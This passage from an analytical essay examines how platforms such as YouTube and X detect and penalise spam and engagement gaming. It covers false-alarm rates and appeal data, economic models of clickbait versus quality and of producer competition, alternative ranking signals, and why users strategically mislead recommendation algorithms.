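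YouTube follows the usual steps, first looking for patterns that ordinary producers rarely create. Its *Spam Policy* gives examples such as near-identical comments under hundreds of videos, channels that agree to subscribe to each other, and a channel that uses the same music and similar AI-generated pictures in every video while a voice reads an AI-written script. Any one of these videos might look normal, so the software has to compare many videos or channels. In its report on disinfocode.eu, a site about the European Union's code on disinformation, YouTube says that machine learning can find material similar to what the company has already removed, even before anyone watches it. This should work better against copies of an old trick than against a new one.

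Human reviewers handle less obvious cases. They can't watch everything, and YouTube tells producers that they may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, those that account for most of its watch time, and its titles and thumbnails. A channel can't earn money if it is "inauthentic", which in YouTube's rules means mass-produced or repetitive. Videos can share an introduction if the rest differs, but a channel of slideshows made from one template, with little commentary, would fail. The decision applies to the whole channel, so a producer can lose the income from good videos because of bad ones.

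Producers found the word "inauthentic" unhelpful. Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content* describes an interview in which YouTube's Matt Halprin divided the category into repetitive videos made from templates, distressing videos made only to attract views, and AI characters who discuss finance, law or health. A staged animal rescue might fall into the second group. Halprin said the rules apply whether or not the producer used AI.

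YouTube has several penalties to choose from:

| Penalty | Effect | What the producer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer recommendations | Channels that mostly re-upload other people's short videos reach fewer viewers | Add original commentary or editing |
| Loss of payment | The whole channel stops earning | Appeal within 21 days, or reapply after 90 |
| Warning or strike | Three strikes within 90 days can end the channel | Take a training course so that a warning expires |
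| Termination | The channel's videos disappear, and the owner may not run any other channel | Appeal once, within a year |

The reduction in recommendations is recent; Hutchinson (2026) reported it in October 2026 in *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*. The reduction is milder than termination, but a producer may find it harder to notice or prove.

YouTube is also testing a way to let producers repair channels it would otherwise terminate. As Hutchinson (2026) explains in *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations*, YouTube locks the channel for 30 days, during which the owner can edit or delete videos, or appeal. If the owner removes the offending videos and the channel passes a review, YouTube unlocks it. An owner who fails the review can still save the channel by deleting every video within the 30 days. An honest producer can therefore keep the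 channel and its subscribers after a misunderstanding, but a spammer can also keep subscribers gained through the deleted videos.

X mainly uses payment to discourage gaming. In July 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would stop paying people who repeatedly ask for engagement, for example by promising to follow everyone who replies. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, X uses its AI system Grok to find such posts. Anyone who does this three or more times loses their share of advertising revenue, and X's policy team considers suspending the account. An operator can therefore publish a penalty without publishing its detection method, although producers can infer from X's threshold that they can probably ask twice without losing revenue.

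X gives the original poster credit for the views that a copied post attracts, even if the copier has added a watermark or a new introduction. Bier said that X had found 1.5 million stolen posts in one payment cycle. If the software identifies the original correctly, copying benefits the original poster, though the copier may still gain followers.

### How false alarms add up

The case for detection depends on how often it catches honest people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform has a million channels, of which 10,000 are spam, and that its detector catches 90% of the spam channels and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 9,000 spam channels and 19,800 honest ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged channels would be honest. This happens because honest channels outnumber spam channels 99 to 1, so even a low error rate flags many of them.

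If the platform reduced the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the detector would flag 990 honest channels, about a tenth of all flagged channels. Doing so without missing more spam would require a much better detector. The platform could instead ask people to check every flag. If reviewers judged nine out of ten channels correctly, the platform would penalise 8,100 spam channels and 1,980 honest ones, but it would have to pay for 28,800 reviews.

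The same detector does far better where spam is common. Among 20,000 newly created channels, half of them spam, it would flag 9,000 spam channels and only 200 honest ones. An operator can therefore reasonably let software act alone on new accounts with no audience, where spam is probably common and a mistake does little damage. The case for doing this is much weaker with channels that have been running for years.

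According to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*, YouTube terminated about 12 million channels in 2025, mostly for spam and other deceptive or repetitive content. Even if 99% of those decisions were correct, YouTube would have wrongly terminated about 120,000 channels.

Several producers say this happened to them. PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* reports that the animator Nani Josh lost a channel with 650,000 subscribers in November 2025 and said YouTube rejected the appeal within five minutes. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* describes a film channel and a true crime channel that YouTube restored after their owners complained publicly on X. It also covers an electric car channel that lost its income to an automated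 decision, got it back after a human review, and was terminated for spam months later. If public complaints work better than appeals, producers with few followers are at a disadvantage.

YouTube responded by checking hundreds of the cases people had raised on social media. It upheld the vast majority of its decisions and reversed a handful, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*. The company also said it needs automation because people upload hundreds of hours of video every minute. The check is some evidence that most complaints were unfounded, but YouTube was reviewing its own decisions under its own rules.

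Appeal figures also leave it uncertain how often removals are mistaken. In the last quarter of 2019, YouTube removed 5.9 million videos for all kinds of rule violations. Producers appealed against 109,000 of the removals and won 24,000 appeals, or 22% (Tubefilter, 2020). YouTube's Matt Koval argued that this rate was reasonable, since a very high one would suggest careless removals and a very low one would suggest that YouTube never corrected its mistakes. But the reversals were only 0.4% of all removals. If the videos that nobody appealed for had the same error rate as the others, YouTube would have been wrong about 1.3 million. The true number is probably between 24,000 and 1.3 million, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but some of them don't.

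More recently, large platforms in Europe reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged over about two years, according to El Español's *La DSA obliga a las 'big tech' a revertir casi 50 millones* (2026). That figure covers many platforms and every kind of rule, so the rate for spam alone could be quite different.

### Producers who never show their faces

False alarms affect some honest producers more than others. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports complaints from people who make videos without appearing in them that YouTube's recommendations now favour visible hosts, so their work loses viewers along with mass-produced AI videos. Outsiders can't check this without YouTube's data, but it could easily happen. Mass-produced AI videos often have a synthetic voice and stock pictures. A historian who narrates over old photographs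 makes videos that look similar, and software trained on past removals may not tell them apart.

YouTube's written rules also give some advantage to people who appear on camera. The rules list videos that primarily feature the uploader among the acceptable uses of other people's material. A historian can satisfy them in other ways, such as by adding original commentary, but a reviewer can check for a face more quickly.

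A detector that relied on faces would stop the historian but let through channels that hire actors to appear on camera. Tani and Massara (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*, describe channels on which actors read scripts while posing as independent political commentators.

YouTube is testing another signal, a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop (low-quality AI-generated material) on a five-point scale. Constantin reports doubts about its accuracy and worries that Google will use the answers to train its own video models. Viewers can say whether a video was worth watching, but they may not know how it was made. The historian might do well in a survey about quality but badly in one that asked viewers to guess whether AI was involved.

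### Leaks, late penalties and mixed motives

Secrecy is a weak defence, as Hardt and colleagues warned. In 2024, internal documents describing thousands of the features that Google's search software can record leaked onto the web. Google warned people not to draw conclusions from information that might be outdated or out of context. This reply is partly fair, because a list of features is of limited use without their weights, and each update makes old knowledge less valuable. But site owners can also learn from how their rankings change after each update.

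Operators also have to tell honest producers enough to follow the rules. They usually publish what they forbid and keep quiet about how they detect it. This leaves producers who have lost a channel guessing what went wrong, and some say they never got an explanation even after YouTube restored their channels. YouTube says it is working on more specific explanations, including where in a video the problem occurs. The same information would help a spammer avoid the detector next time. Experiments on disclosure can help show how serious this risk is.

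Penalties often arrive after gaming has paid off. In January 2026 YouTube acted against 16 channels of AI-generated videos that had already collected 4.7 billion views. IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* (2026) reports that YouTube terminated eleven, the other five lost all their videos, and the group had been earning an estimated $10 million a year. YouTube can withhold unpaid earnings and deduct penalties from future earnings, but a terminated channel has no future earnings. In the example at the start of this section, a spammer who survives for a year makes $12,000 from a $3,000 site, so losing the site at that point is a weak deterrent.

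Operators reply that people notice only the failures. YouTube says that it often flags channels before their videos spread widely, and few outsiders hear of a spam channel that disappears on its first day. The 12 million terminations in 2025 make this plausible, but they don't show how much gaming remained. Before the January removals, Kapwing, a video-editing software company, found that 21% of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed a new account were AI-generated. Some of these may have been good videos, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much spam gets through.

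Detection also misses material that users have already reported. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, examined more than 1,000 cases in which a platform had left a reported scam online. In 86% of them, the content broke the platform's own rules, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). People brought these cases because they thought the platform was wrong, so the rate for all reported scams is probably lower. The centre's chief executive, Hughes (2026), acknowledges in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that it can't force a platform to act.

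An operator may also have a financial reason not to search hard for gaming, because a platform that sells advertising earns money from gamed views until it removes the videos. YouTube terminated 20 channels in September 2026 only after Tani and Massara's news outlet, Semafor, had exposed the ghost creators, and many of the 16 channels it acted against in January had appeared in Kapwing's research. This timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that YouTube was ignoring the channels. Journalists can only expose channels that are still online, so any action against those channels will follow the publicity.

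YouTube replies that gaming is bad for business. It warns in its payment rules that all producers earn less when advertisers lose trust, and it may refund advertisers after terminating a channel. This gives it good reason to remove videos that embarrass advertisers, but less reason to act against videos that viewers regret watching and advertisers don't mind. Digital Camera World's *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"* found that Bandar Apna Dost, an AI channel with two billion views and estimated earnings of over $4 million a year, still had more than 400 videos online after the January removals. YouTube may have judged that the channel followed its rules, since it doesn't ban videos just for being AI-generated.

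Even perfect enforcement would not stop most everyday gaming. YouTube bans a title that promises a full match when the video shows only a clip, but it allows producers to ask for likes and subscriptions. A video that holds back its answer until the last minute probably breaks no rule. Detection works by separating a minority of offenders from everyone else, so it helps little when ordinary producers use the same tricks because the ranking rewards them.

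## The view that the fault lies in what producers are rewarded for

If thousands of ordinary producers hold back the answer until the last minute of a video, they probably learned to do so from how videos are ranked. On this view, producers supply whatever the ranking rewards, so the remedy is to rank by something other than engagement.

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) cites a forecast that American social media producers would get 59% of their 2026 income from sponsored content and only 24% from the platforms' own payments. Sponsors pay for an audience, and the ranking largely decides who gets one. A change in the ranking therefore affects nearly all of producers' sources of income, while X cuts off only one when it stops paying people who beg for replies.

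### A model of clickbait and quality

In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) work out what producers would make for a platform that ranks by engagement. Each producer makes one item and decides how much to invest in quality and in tricks, such as a misleading thumbnail or an angry tone. Both raise engagement, and tricks do so more cheaply, but quality makes the item better for users while tricks make it worse. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would be willing to watch. Being shown is worth 1 to the producer, who pays for quality and tricks whether or not anyone watches.

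Users limit how much producers can rely on tricks by leaving if their utility falls below zero. A user's utility is how much better off they are watching than doing something else.

Suppose an item has quality *q* and an amount *g* of tricks. A unit of quality costs 1 and tricks cost next to nothing. Engagement is *q + g*, and the user's utility is

*1 + q − g*.

The 1 means that users would get some enjoyment even from an item that nobody had worked on. A producer gets the most engagement by adding tricks until the user is about to leave, which happens at *g = q + 1*. A producer who used fewer would lose the recommendation to a rival who used more. Users are left with a utility of zero however good the items are, because every improvement in quality lets producers add an equal amount of tricks.

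With two producers, neither can settle on a fixed quality, because if one always chose 0.5, the other could choose 0.51 and win every user. In the model's equilibrium, where neither producer can gain by changing behaviour alone, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An item of quality 0.7 then beats its rival 70% of the time, so it earns 0.7 on average, which equals its cost. Users see the better of the two items, whose quality averages two thirds.

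If the platform recommended items at random, neither quality nor tricks would make a producer's items more likely to be shown, so producers would invest in neither and users would get a utility of 1. If the platform could rank by quality alone, producers would compete just as hard on quality but wouldn't use tricks.

| How the platform ranks | Quality users see | Tricks users see | Engagement | Users' utility |
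|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This toy case assumes that users are all alike, agree on what quality is, and know how good an item is before they watch it, although clickbait works largely because people don't. The comparison with random recommendation also depends on the assumption that an item nobody has worked on is worth 1 to users. If it were worth nothing, random recommendation would leave them with zero as well. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking never beats random recommendation when users are all alike, but they also construct a case with two kinds of user in which it does. The toy case is good evidence that competition can use up what users gain from quality, but it gives little reason to think that real feeds are worse than random ones.

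### Why the best items also carry tricks

In the toy case, the highest-quality item also has the most tricks. More generally in the model, quality and tricks rise together because users tolerate more tricks from an item that is otherwise good. Viewers will put up with a silly title on an excellent documentary but not on a dull one. If users differ in their patience, this still holds among items aimed at the same kind of user, though not necessarily across the whole platform. A filter that removed the items with the most tricks would therefore remove some of the best work.

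Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users about the top tweets in their feeds. They used the anger readers saw in a tweet as a measure of tricks, and its number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed, where it was almost zero for non-political tweets. These correlations are weak, and likes are a doubtful measure of quality. People may simply like angry tweets, in which case the correlation would show that anger attracts likes rather than that it accompanies quality.

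In the model, making tricks more expensive can lower the quality that users see. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to control gaming through enforcement, which works by raising that cost. In the toy case, no producer will spend more than 1, since that is all a recommendation is worth. When tricks are free, a producer can spend the whole sum on quality. If a unit of tricks costs 0.25, a producer who wants to offer a quality of 0.6 also needs 1.6 units of tricks to stay competitive. Those tricks cost 0.4, which uses up the rest of the budget. The best quality that anyone offers falls from 1 to 0.6, and the average quality that users see falls from 0.67 to 0.34.

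Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform might raise quality by publishing its ranking metric, because producers would no longer waste effort on working out how to game it. Experiments on disclosure could test this prediction. It concerns only quality, and users in the example are very slightly better off when tricks cost 0.25, with a utility of about 0.02 rather than zero, because producers sometimes economise on tricks. The result also applies only while tricks cost less than quality. Mild enforcement can therefore be worse for quality than none, but if enforcement pushed the cost of tricks above 1, producers in the toy case would give them up and put everything into quality.

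Surprisingly, a platform can get less engagement by ranking for engagement than by ranking for quality. This can't happen when users are all alike, as the table shows, but it can when some tolerate more tricks than others. An item full of tricks drives away the least tolerant users, and one with few tricks loses the more tolerant users to rivals that use more, so each producer aims at one kind of user. If there are ten kinds in equal numbers, a producer can hope to win roughly a tenth of the audience, and it isn't worth putting much more than a tenth as much into quality as it would to win everybody. When the platform ranks by quality, a single good item can win everybody, so producers compete for the whole audience. For any number *N* of kinds, there are cases in which the average quality users see is at most 1/*N* under engagement ranking but two thirds under quality ranking.

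If users' tolerance for tricks is also fairly low, tricks can't make up for the engagement lost when quality falls. A platform that cared only about advertising would then do better to ignore engagement. The proof shows that such cases exist, using two producers, tricks that take no effort, and tolerances chosen to produce this result. It doesn't show whether any particular platform's users are like that.

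### How producers compete for exposure

Other researchers had already modelled competition between producers. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) proposed using the Shapley value, a game-theory rule that rewards participants for what they contribute, to divide exposure in a stable and fair way. Jagadeesan and others described items by many features and asked when producers specialise. Hron and others studied the effect of noise in the recommendations, and Yao and others had producers compete for engagement. Immorlica and colleagues point out that producers in these models care only about recommendations or scores, and have no way to raise a score while making the user worse off, a possibility their own model adds.

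Even a platform that could measure quality perfectly would have to decide how to divide exposure among items. Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, find that the best division depends on the platform's aim. If it wants users to see the best possible items, it should always show the top one. If it wants to raise the average quality of all uploads, and each further unit of quality is harder to produce than the last, it should divide exposure equally among all but the worst. A platform that wants some of both should give the last item no exposure, the middle ones equal shares, and the top one at least as much as each of the others.

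Suppose there are three producers and an item of quality *q* costs *q*² to make. If the top item gets all the exposure, users see an average quality of 0.75, while the average upload is 0.50. If the top two share the exposure equally, users see an average of 0.62 and the average upload rises to 0.56. A single big prize makes effort very uneven, which is wasteful when high quality is disproportionately expensive.

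Quality also depends on the number of producers. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) shows that average quality would sink towards zero if the total reward were fixed and newcomers could keep joining. A thousand identical producers who share a reward of 1 can each spend only a thousandth of it, on average, without making a loss. Some reward rules unintentionally keep newcomers out. If only the top few places earn anything, competition among existing producers has already removed the profit, so a newcomer with the same costs can't expect to gain by joining. If rewards are proportional to quality, as is common on streaming platforms, newcomers will join whenever they can make low-quality items cheaply enough.

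Zhu and colleagues propose an entry fee that the platform adds to the reward pool. The fee discourages people who would put in little effort, and the larger pool gives the rest a reason to put in more. The fee would also discourage people who post for a few friends or can't afford it, and the model doesn't include that loss.

A better measure of quality would not get rid of every unwanted recommendation. Chen and colleagues model a platform that is funded by advertising and rewards producers' effort with exposure. Even when the platform knows exactly what everybody wants and nobody games the system, it shows viewers some items they would rather not watch, because the extra audience encourages able producers to work harder. As advertising income per view rises, the platform rewards able producers with more money and less exposure, and viewers get fewer items they don't want.

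Producers may also magnify a platform's mistakes about taste. Platforms usually smooth their estimates of what a user likes to avoid reading too much into a few clicks. Producers who chase those estimates then make items that fit the smoothed estimate rather than the user's actual taste. Wang, Xu and Li (2025) find in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* that a platform should smooth less when producers respond to its estimates, at least for users who like popular material. Simulations based on film ratings and Amazon reviews gave the same result.

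A better ranking might also come too late. *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets* (Zhu, Cheung and Xie, 2025) models a market in which users tend to choose what is already popular, and shows that such a market can settle at different outcomes depending on where it starts. A platform that corrects its ranking after ten years of clickbait may not get the producers it would have had if it had used the better ranking from the start.

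### What a ranking could reward instead

The simplest alternative is to ask users what they thought. Very few of them will answer, so the platform trains a model on the answers it gets to predict what everyone else would have said. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that asks randomly chosen Facebook users how well the short video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the company's old rules picked out a video as a match, they were right 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the survey model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

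*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) also reports gains in both satisfaction and watch time from a video ranking trained on questionnaires. If such results are typical, a platform can pay more attention to what users say without losing business.

A platform can also wait to see whether the user comes back. A misleading thumbnail can get someone to click but is less likely to bring them back. Pinterest, where people save pictures for later, rewarded items that users returned to after saving them. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on saved items rose by between 1% and 1.4% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group.

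Waiting to see whether users return is slow, so Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. When they predicted who would return the next day, adding these answers raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the post was worth the user's time or matched their interests made no significant difference to accuracy. In a 14-day test, a ranking that used predicted answers to the question about returning reduced "not interested" clicks by 2.6 percentage points and reports by 1.4, but raised sessions per user by only 0.03 percentage points. The test was too short to tell whether users were better off months later.

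Other proposals rely on the judgment of people besides the individual viewer. A platform can give more space to sources that experts rate highly, or to posts that people on opposite sides of a political divide both value. The second idea removes the reward for pleasing one side by insulting the other. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested versions of both in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, with 9,386 people around the 2024 American election. For six months, a browser extension rearranged some participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds using one of five alternative rankings, while a control group kept the normal feeds.

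Across all five rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This small change would undo about two and a half years of the gap's average rise in the United States. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X, so a platform would not necessarily lose much by adopting such a ranking.

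The individual rankings had different effects. Adding news from 95 credible and politically varied sources reduced hostility between the parties, but people knew no more about the news and reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. A ranking that favoured constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage reduced hostility by about as much, with no significant harm to users' experience. The most direct test of cross-group approval was a ranking that used a language model to predict which political posts both Republicans and Democrats would value. This ranking's effect on hostility was too small to distinguish from chance, and people spent less time on X.

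### Whether a new measure would bring new tricks

Critics object that all these measures are proxies too, because no platform can observe quality directly. Goodhart's law applies to survey answers and return visits as much as to clicks. Immorlica and colleagues accept that platforms often can't observe quality, but suggest that a platform could approximate it with occasional user feedback.

The toy case shows roughly how good the approximation has to be. Suppose the platform ranks by a new score, *q + kg*, where *k* is the number of points that a unit of tricks adds. Engagement has a *k* of 1, and a perfect measure of quality would have a *k* of 0. If a unit of tricks costs 0.25 and a unit of quality costs 1, tricks are the cheaper way to gain a point whenever *k* is above 0.25. At a *k* of 0.3, producers still add tricks until users are about to leave, while at 0.2 they use none. The switch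 is this abrupt only because every cost and benefit in the example rises in a straight line, but the new measure can clearly still reward tricks, as long as it rewards them by less than they cost. Enforcement and a better objective therefore complement each other, since enforcement raises the cost of tricks and a better objective lowers their reward. If tricks are free, however, any measure that rewards them at all will fail.

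Ranking by survey answers probably rewards tricks less than ranking by clicks, because viewers who feel cheated can say so. But the platform ranks by predicted answers, and Meta derives those predictions partly from its predictions of engagement. So a producer who raises the chance of a like may also raise the predicted survey answer, even if viewers would be disappointed. Expert ratings of news organisations are harder to exploit with any one article, but they give publishers a reason to lobby the experts, and they leave out new, unrated publishers. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's grading example, a mixture of measures may be safer than any one of them.

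The trials can't settle the matter because they gave producers little reason to change. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which tries to correct for bias in satisfaction data, reports better results on every measure in a seven-day test in which each comparison used 5% of a video platform's main feed. A producer whose audience mostly still sees the old ranking will carry on as before. The same is true of Stray and colleagues' experiment with a browser extension. They expect a platform-wide change to do more good than their experiment did, because producers would start to make more constructive posts. Producers might equally learn to make posts that the software wrongly rates as constructive, and nobody can find out which will happen until a platform changes the ranking for everyone, as Facebook did in 2018.

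Surveys also depend on who answers them. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that a research news service had very low engagement with its weekly surveys, even though its designers had tried to keep them short. Platforms can give more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond, but this works only if those who do respond resemble the rest of their group.

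Even when users answer honestly, the result depends on which question they are asked. In Bakhshi and colleagues' study, users' answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with their answers about whether a video was worth their time, so the two questions would often favour different videos. The researchers preferred the question about returning because it predicts return visits, which is what a platform wants to know. But people can expect to come back to something they wish they could give up, and a ranking built on that question would count this as a success.

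## The view that users game systems because they lack a better way to be heard

Platforms choose which users to survey and what to ask them. Everyone else can express their preferences only through clicks, skips and watch time. These signals are imprecise because a click both selects what the user watches now and shapes what the feed shows later. Someone who would enjoy one gossip video but doesn't want ten more has no way to say so while watching it, so they skip it.

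On this view, users often game a system to tell it something or to protect themselves from its mistakes. Its proponents want platforms to give users more control and better reasons to trust them. Detecting gaming would help little, since a viewer who skips a video breaks no rule. A measure that users couldn't influence might even make things worse by removing the only way some of them have to complain.

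### Why users mislead a platform that wants to help them

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, find that users can have reason to mislead a platform even when it shares their aims exactly. They surveyed TikTok users, most of whom said they tried to shape their feeds, and studied the effects with a Stackelberg game in which the platform first commits to a rule for turning behaviour into recommendations. It then shows new users a mixture of content, records what they watch, and recommends the kind that seems to suit them best. Users know the rule, so they consider how their first choices will affect their later feed.

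A simplified version with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose 60% of new users are football fans, who enjoy every football video and every comedy. The other 40% are chess fans, who enjoy 90% of chess videos and 90% of comedies. Neither group enjoys the other's favourite topic. The platform shows each new user one video, then fills the rest of their feed with either football or chess. A user gains 1 point for watching a video they enjoy, loses 1 for watching one they don't, and gains 2 if their feed is on their favourite topic. The platform's goal is to maximise users' points.

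Suppose 100 users are each shown a comedy as their first video. If they all watch what they enjoy, 60 football fans and 36 chess fans watch it, and only chess fans skip it. The platform's best guess is therefore that someone who watches is a football fan and someone who skips is a chess fan. A chess fan who would enjoy the comedy skips it, because watching earns 1 point but leads to a worthless football feed, while skipping leads to a chess feed worth 2. If the first video is instead a dull one about chess, a chess fan watches it, because watching loses a point but secures the chess feed, while skipping would make them look like a football fan.

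The minority therefore avoids popular content it likes and sits through even bad content in its own niche, while the majority can behave naturally. In the platform's records, chess fans never watch comedies and never tire of chess, and the platform can't detect the mistake from those records. A platform that knew who the chess fans were could have given them both the comedy and the chess feed, for 3 points.

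In the full model, users see many videos, and chance affects how many they watch. Haupt and colleagues prove that if the platform serves at least two kinds of content and users care enough about their later feeds, then under mild conditions some users will misrepresent their tastes. Exaggeration can also hurt other members of the same group. Once most chess fans watch every chess video, someone who watches nine in ten looks less like a chess fan and has to exaggerate too.

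Haupt and colleagues propose three remedies, and each has a cost:

- The platform can treat minorities as larger than its data suggest. If it counted each chess fan twice, the 36 who watch a comedy would outweigh the 60 football fans, and chess fans could watch comedies without worrying. But football fans whose first video was a comedy would get a chess feed.
- The platform can promise to ignore what people do with content that nearly everyone likes, which works like an automatic private mode. Chess fans could again watch comedies, but the platform would have less evidence and would guess wrong more often.
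- The platform can change what it shows new users. Comedies please almost everyone but reveal little about them, while chess videos reveal a lot and bore most people. The platform would look for videos that do better on one count without doing worse on the other.

A platform could also anticipate strategic behaviour, as the lender does when it raises its cutoff. Haupt and colleagues prove that this would leave users at least as well off. But the platform would need to know people's true tastes, and most of its data come from users who are already adjusting their behaviour. Likes, follows and "not interested" buttons are more useful for learning those tastes, because people can use them without giving up a video they want to see.

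### What strategic users do to a platform's data

Users who mislead a platform about their tastes can improve its recommendations, which can benefit the platform too. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) gives the example of a film service that sorts its users into horror fans, comedy fans and people who like both. Suppose one user enjoys eight in ten horror films and two in ten comedies. If they click on everything they enjoy, the service classifies them as liking both and recommends an even mixture, of which they click on half. If they ignore all comedies, it classifies them as a horror fan and recommends horror 99% of the time. They then click on about 79% of its recommendations, so they see more films they like and the service gets more clicks. The user's strategy makes up for the service's crude categories. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic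 behaviour never hurts a platform whose interests match the user's, as long as the platform keeps the same algorithm.

This becomes a problem when the service considers a change. Suppose a new filter would remove nearly all violent or offensive films, including the horror films this user likes and the comedies they dislike. The service has no record of the user clicking on comedies, so it predicts that the filter will reduce clicks. In fact, the user would start clicking on the good comedies and ignoring horror. The service would then conclude that they like comedies, and since the filter had removed the bad ones, they would click on nearly everything it recommended. The service might therefore reject a change that would have benefited everyone.

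This example is contrived, but Cen and colleagues prove that predictions can be badly wrong even when the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform has a very detailed model of its users. A small change can make a strategic user switch from one way of behaving to another. If users just clicked on what they liked, a detailed enough model would predict their response to any reasonably well-behaved new algorithm.

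Better models of users can also backfire. If the film service added a fourth category that fitted the user's selective clicking more closely but came with a worse feed, ignoring comedies would no longer get them the feed they wanted. They would have to behave even less naturally, and both they and the service might end up worse off. Switching from likes to another signal, such as how long people pause over each post, helps only until users learn about it and change how they scroll.

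Cen and colleagues recommend removing the reason to strategise. They call an algorithm trustworthy if it meets two conditions. Let *U*(natural) be what a user gets in the long run by responding to each recommendation on its merits, and *U*(best) what they would get from the cleverest strategy. Then

*U*(natural) ≥ *U*(best) and *U*(natural) ≥ *κ*,

where *κ* is a guaranteed minimum. The minimum matters because a feed of videos that everybody hates would meet the first condition, since no strategy could improve it.

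A feed may fail the first condition because its categories don't fit the user, because it is optimised for something the user doesn't want, or because it can't detect the user's mood. Someone who sometimes wants junk and sometimes documentaries may keep two YouTube accounts so that watching one doesn't spoil the recommendations for the other. Cen and colleagues suggest letting people switch between several feeds, such as a personalised one and a chronological one, which would make the second account unnecessary. They also suggest that platforms make feedback easy to give and act on it, so that users can say when the categories don't fit them.

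The definition leaves out whether users believe the platform. Cen and colleagues assume that users know exactly how the algorithm works, but real users rely on theories picked up from experience or from each other. Someone who wrongly thinks that one click will flood their feed has the same reason to skip a video as someone who is right. So a platform with a trustworthy feed would also have to convince users that they can trust it. Not every platform will want to make that effort, because it has little to gain from users' trust if they can't easily leave and it doesn't need reliable data for future algorithms.

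### How far ahead a user has to plan

Users may also mislead a platform unintentionally by staying longer than they wanted with something they don't much value. In the model from *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025), a user decides rationally whether to open a recommendation, but impulse determines how long they stay. The platform values total watch time.

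Suppose a user stays 20 minutes when they open a gossip video and 10 when they open a lecture, but gets 8 points of lasting value from the gossip and 10 from the lecture. If they open everything, the platform will recommend gossip. To make lectures more profitable for the platform, the user has to refuse more than half of the gossip videos, so that each gossip recommendation brings in less than 10 minutes on average. The user loses 8 points of value with each refusal.

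How hard this is depends on what other users want. The platform may start with lectures if enough users want them, but if most want gossip, it starts with gossip, and a user who wants to steer it toward lectures does best to refuse gossip outright. Let *γ* be how much the user cares about the next recommendation compared with the current one, so that *γ* = 0.9 means 90% as much. Accepting gossip forever is worth 8/(1 − *γ*). If a single refusal is enough to show the platform what the user wants, refusing once and getting lectures from then on is worth 10*γ*/(1 − *γ*). Refusing is better when 10*γ* is greater than 8, which means *γ* is above 0.8.

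Shirali turns this into a planning horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), which is roughly the number of recommendations a user thinks ahead. The burden of alignment is the shortest horizon at which steering pays. If *r* is the value of each kind of video, it equals

*r*(lecture) / [*r*(lecture) − *r*(gossip)] = 10/(10 − 8) = 5.

A user who thinks more than five recommendations ahead gives up one video and then gets what they want, while a user who doesn't opens all the gossip and loses 2 points on every recommendation for as long as they use the platform. The user has to think more than 10 recommendations ahead if gossip is worth 9 points, but only more than two ahead if it is worth 5. Tempting content is therefore hardest to escape when it is also fairly good, because refusing it means giving up a lot for an alternative that is only slightly better.

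A button for showing disinterest can reduce the burden. Suppose pressing it takes 1 point of effort. Users no longer have to refuse every gossip video to make themselves understood. They can press the button and still open almost half of the gossip videos, which is few enough to keep gossip unprofitable for the platform. While they are signalling, they now get about 4 − 1 = 3 points instead of nothing, and the burden falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps less when the gossip is more addictive. If people stayed with each gossip video for 40 minutes, they could open only a quarter of them, and the burden would be 4.5.

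Shirali assumes that the platform knows how each kind of user behaves and responds to maximize watch time. A real platform might ignore the button, which audits of user controls can check. The model still gives a reason to build the button even if few people will use it. Refusing content they would enjoy is hard for people who are tired after work.

### Acting together

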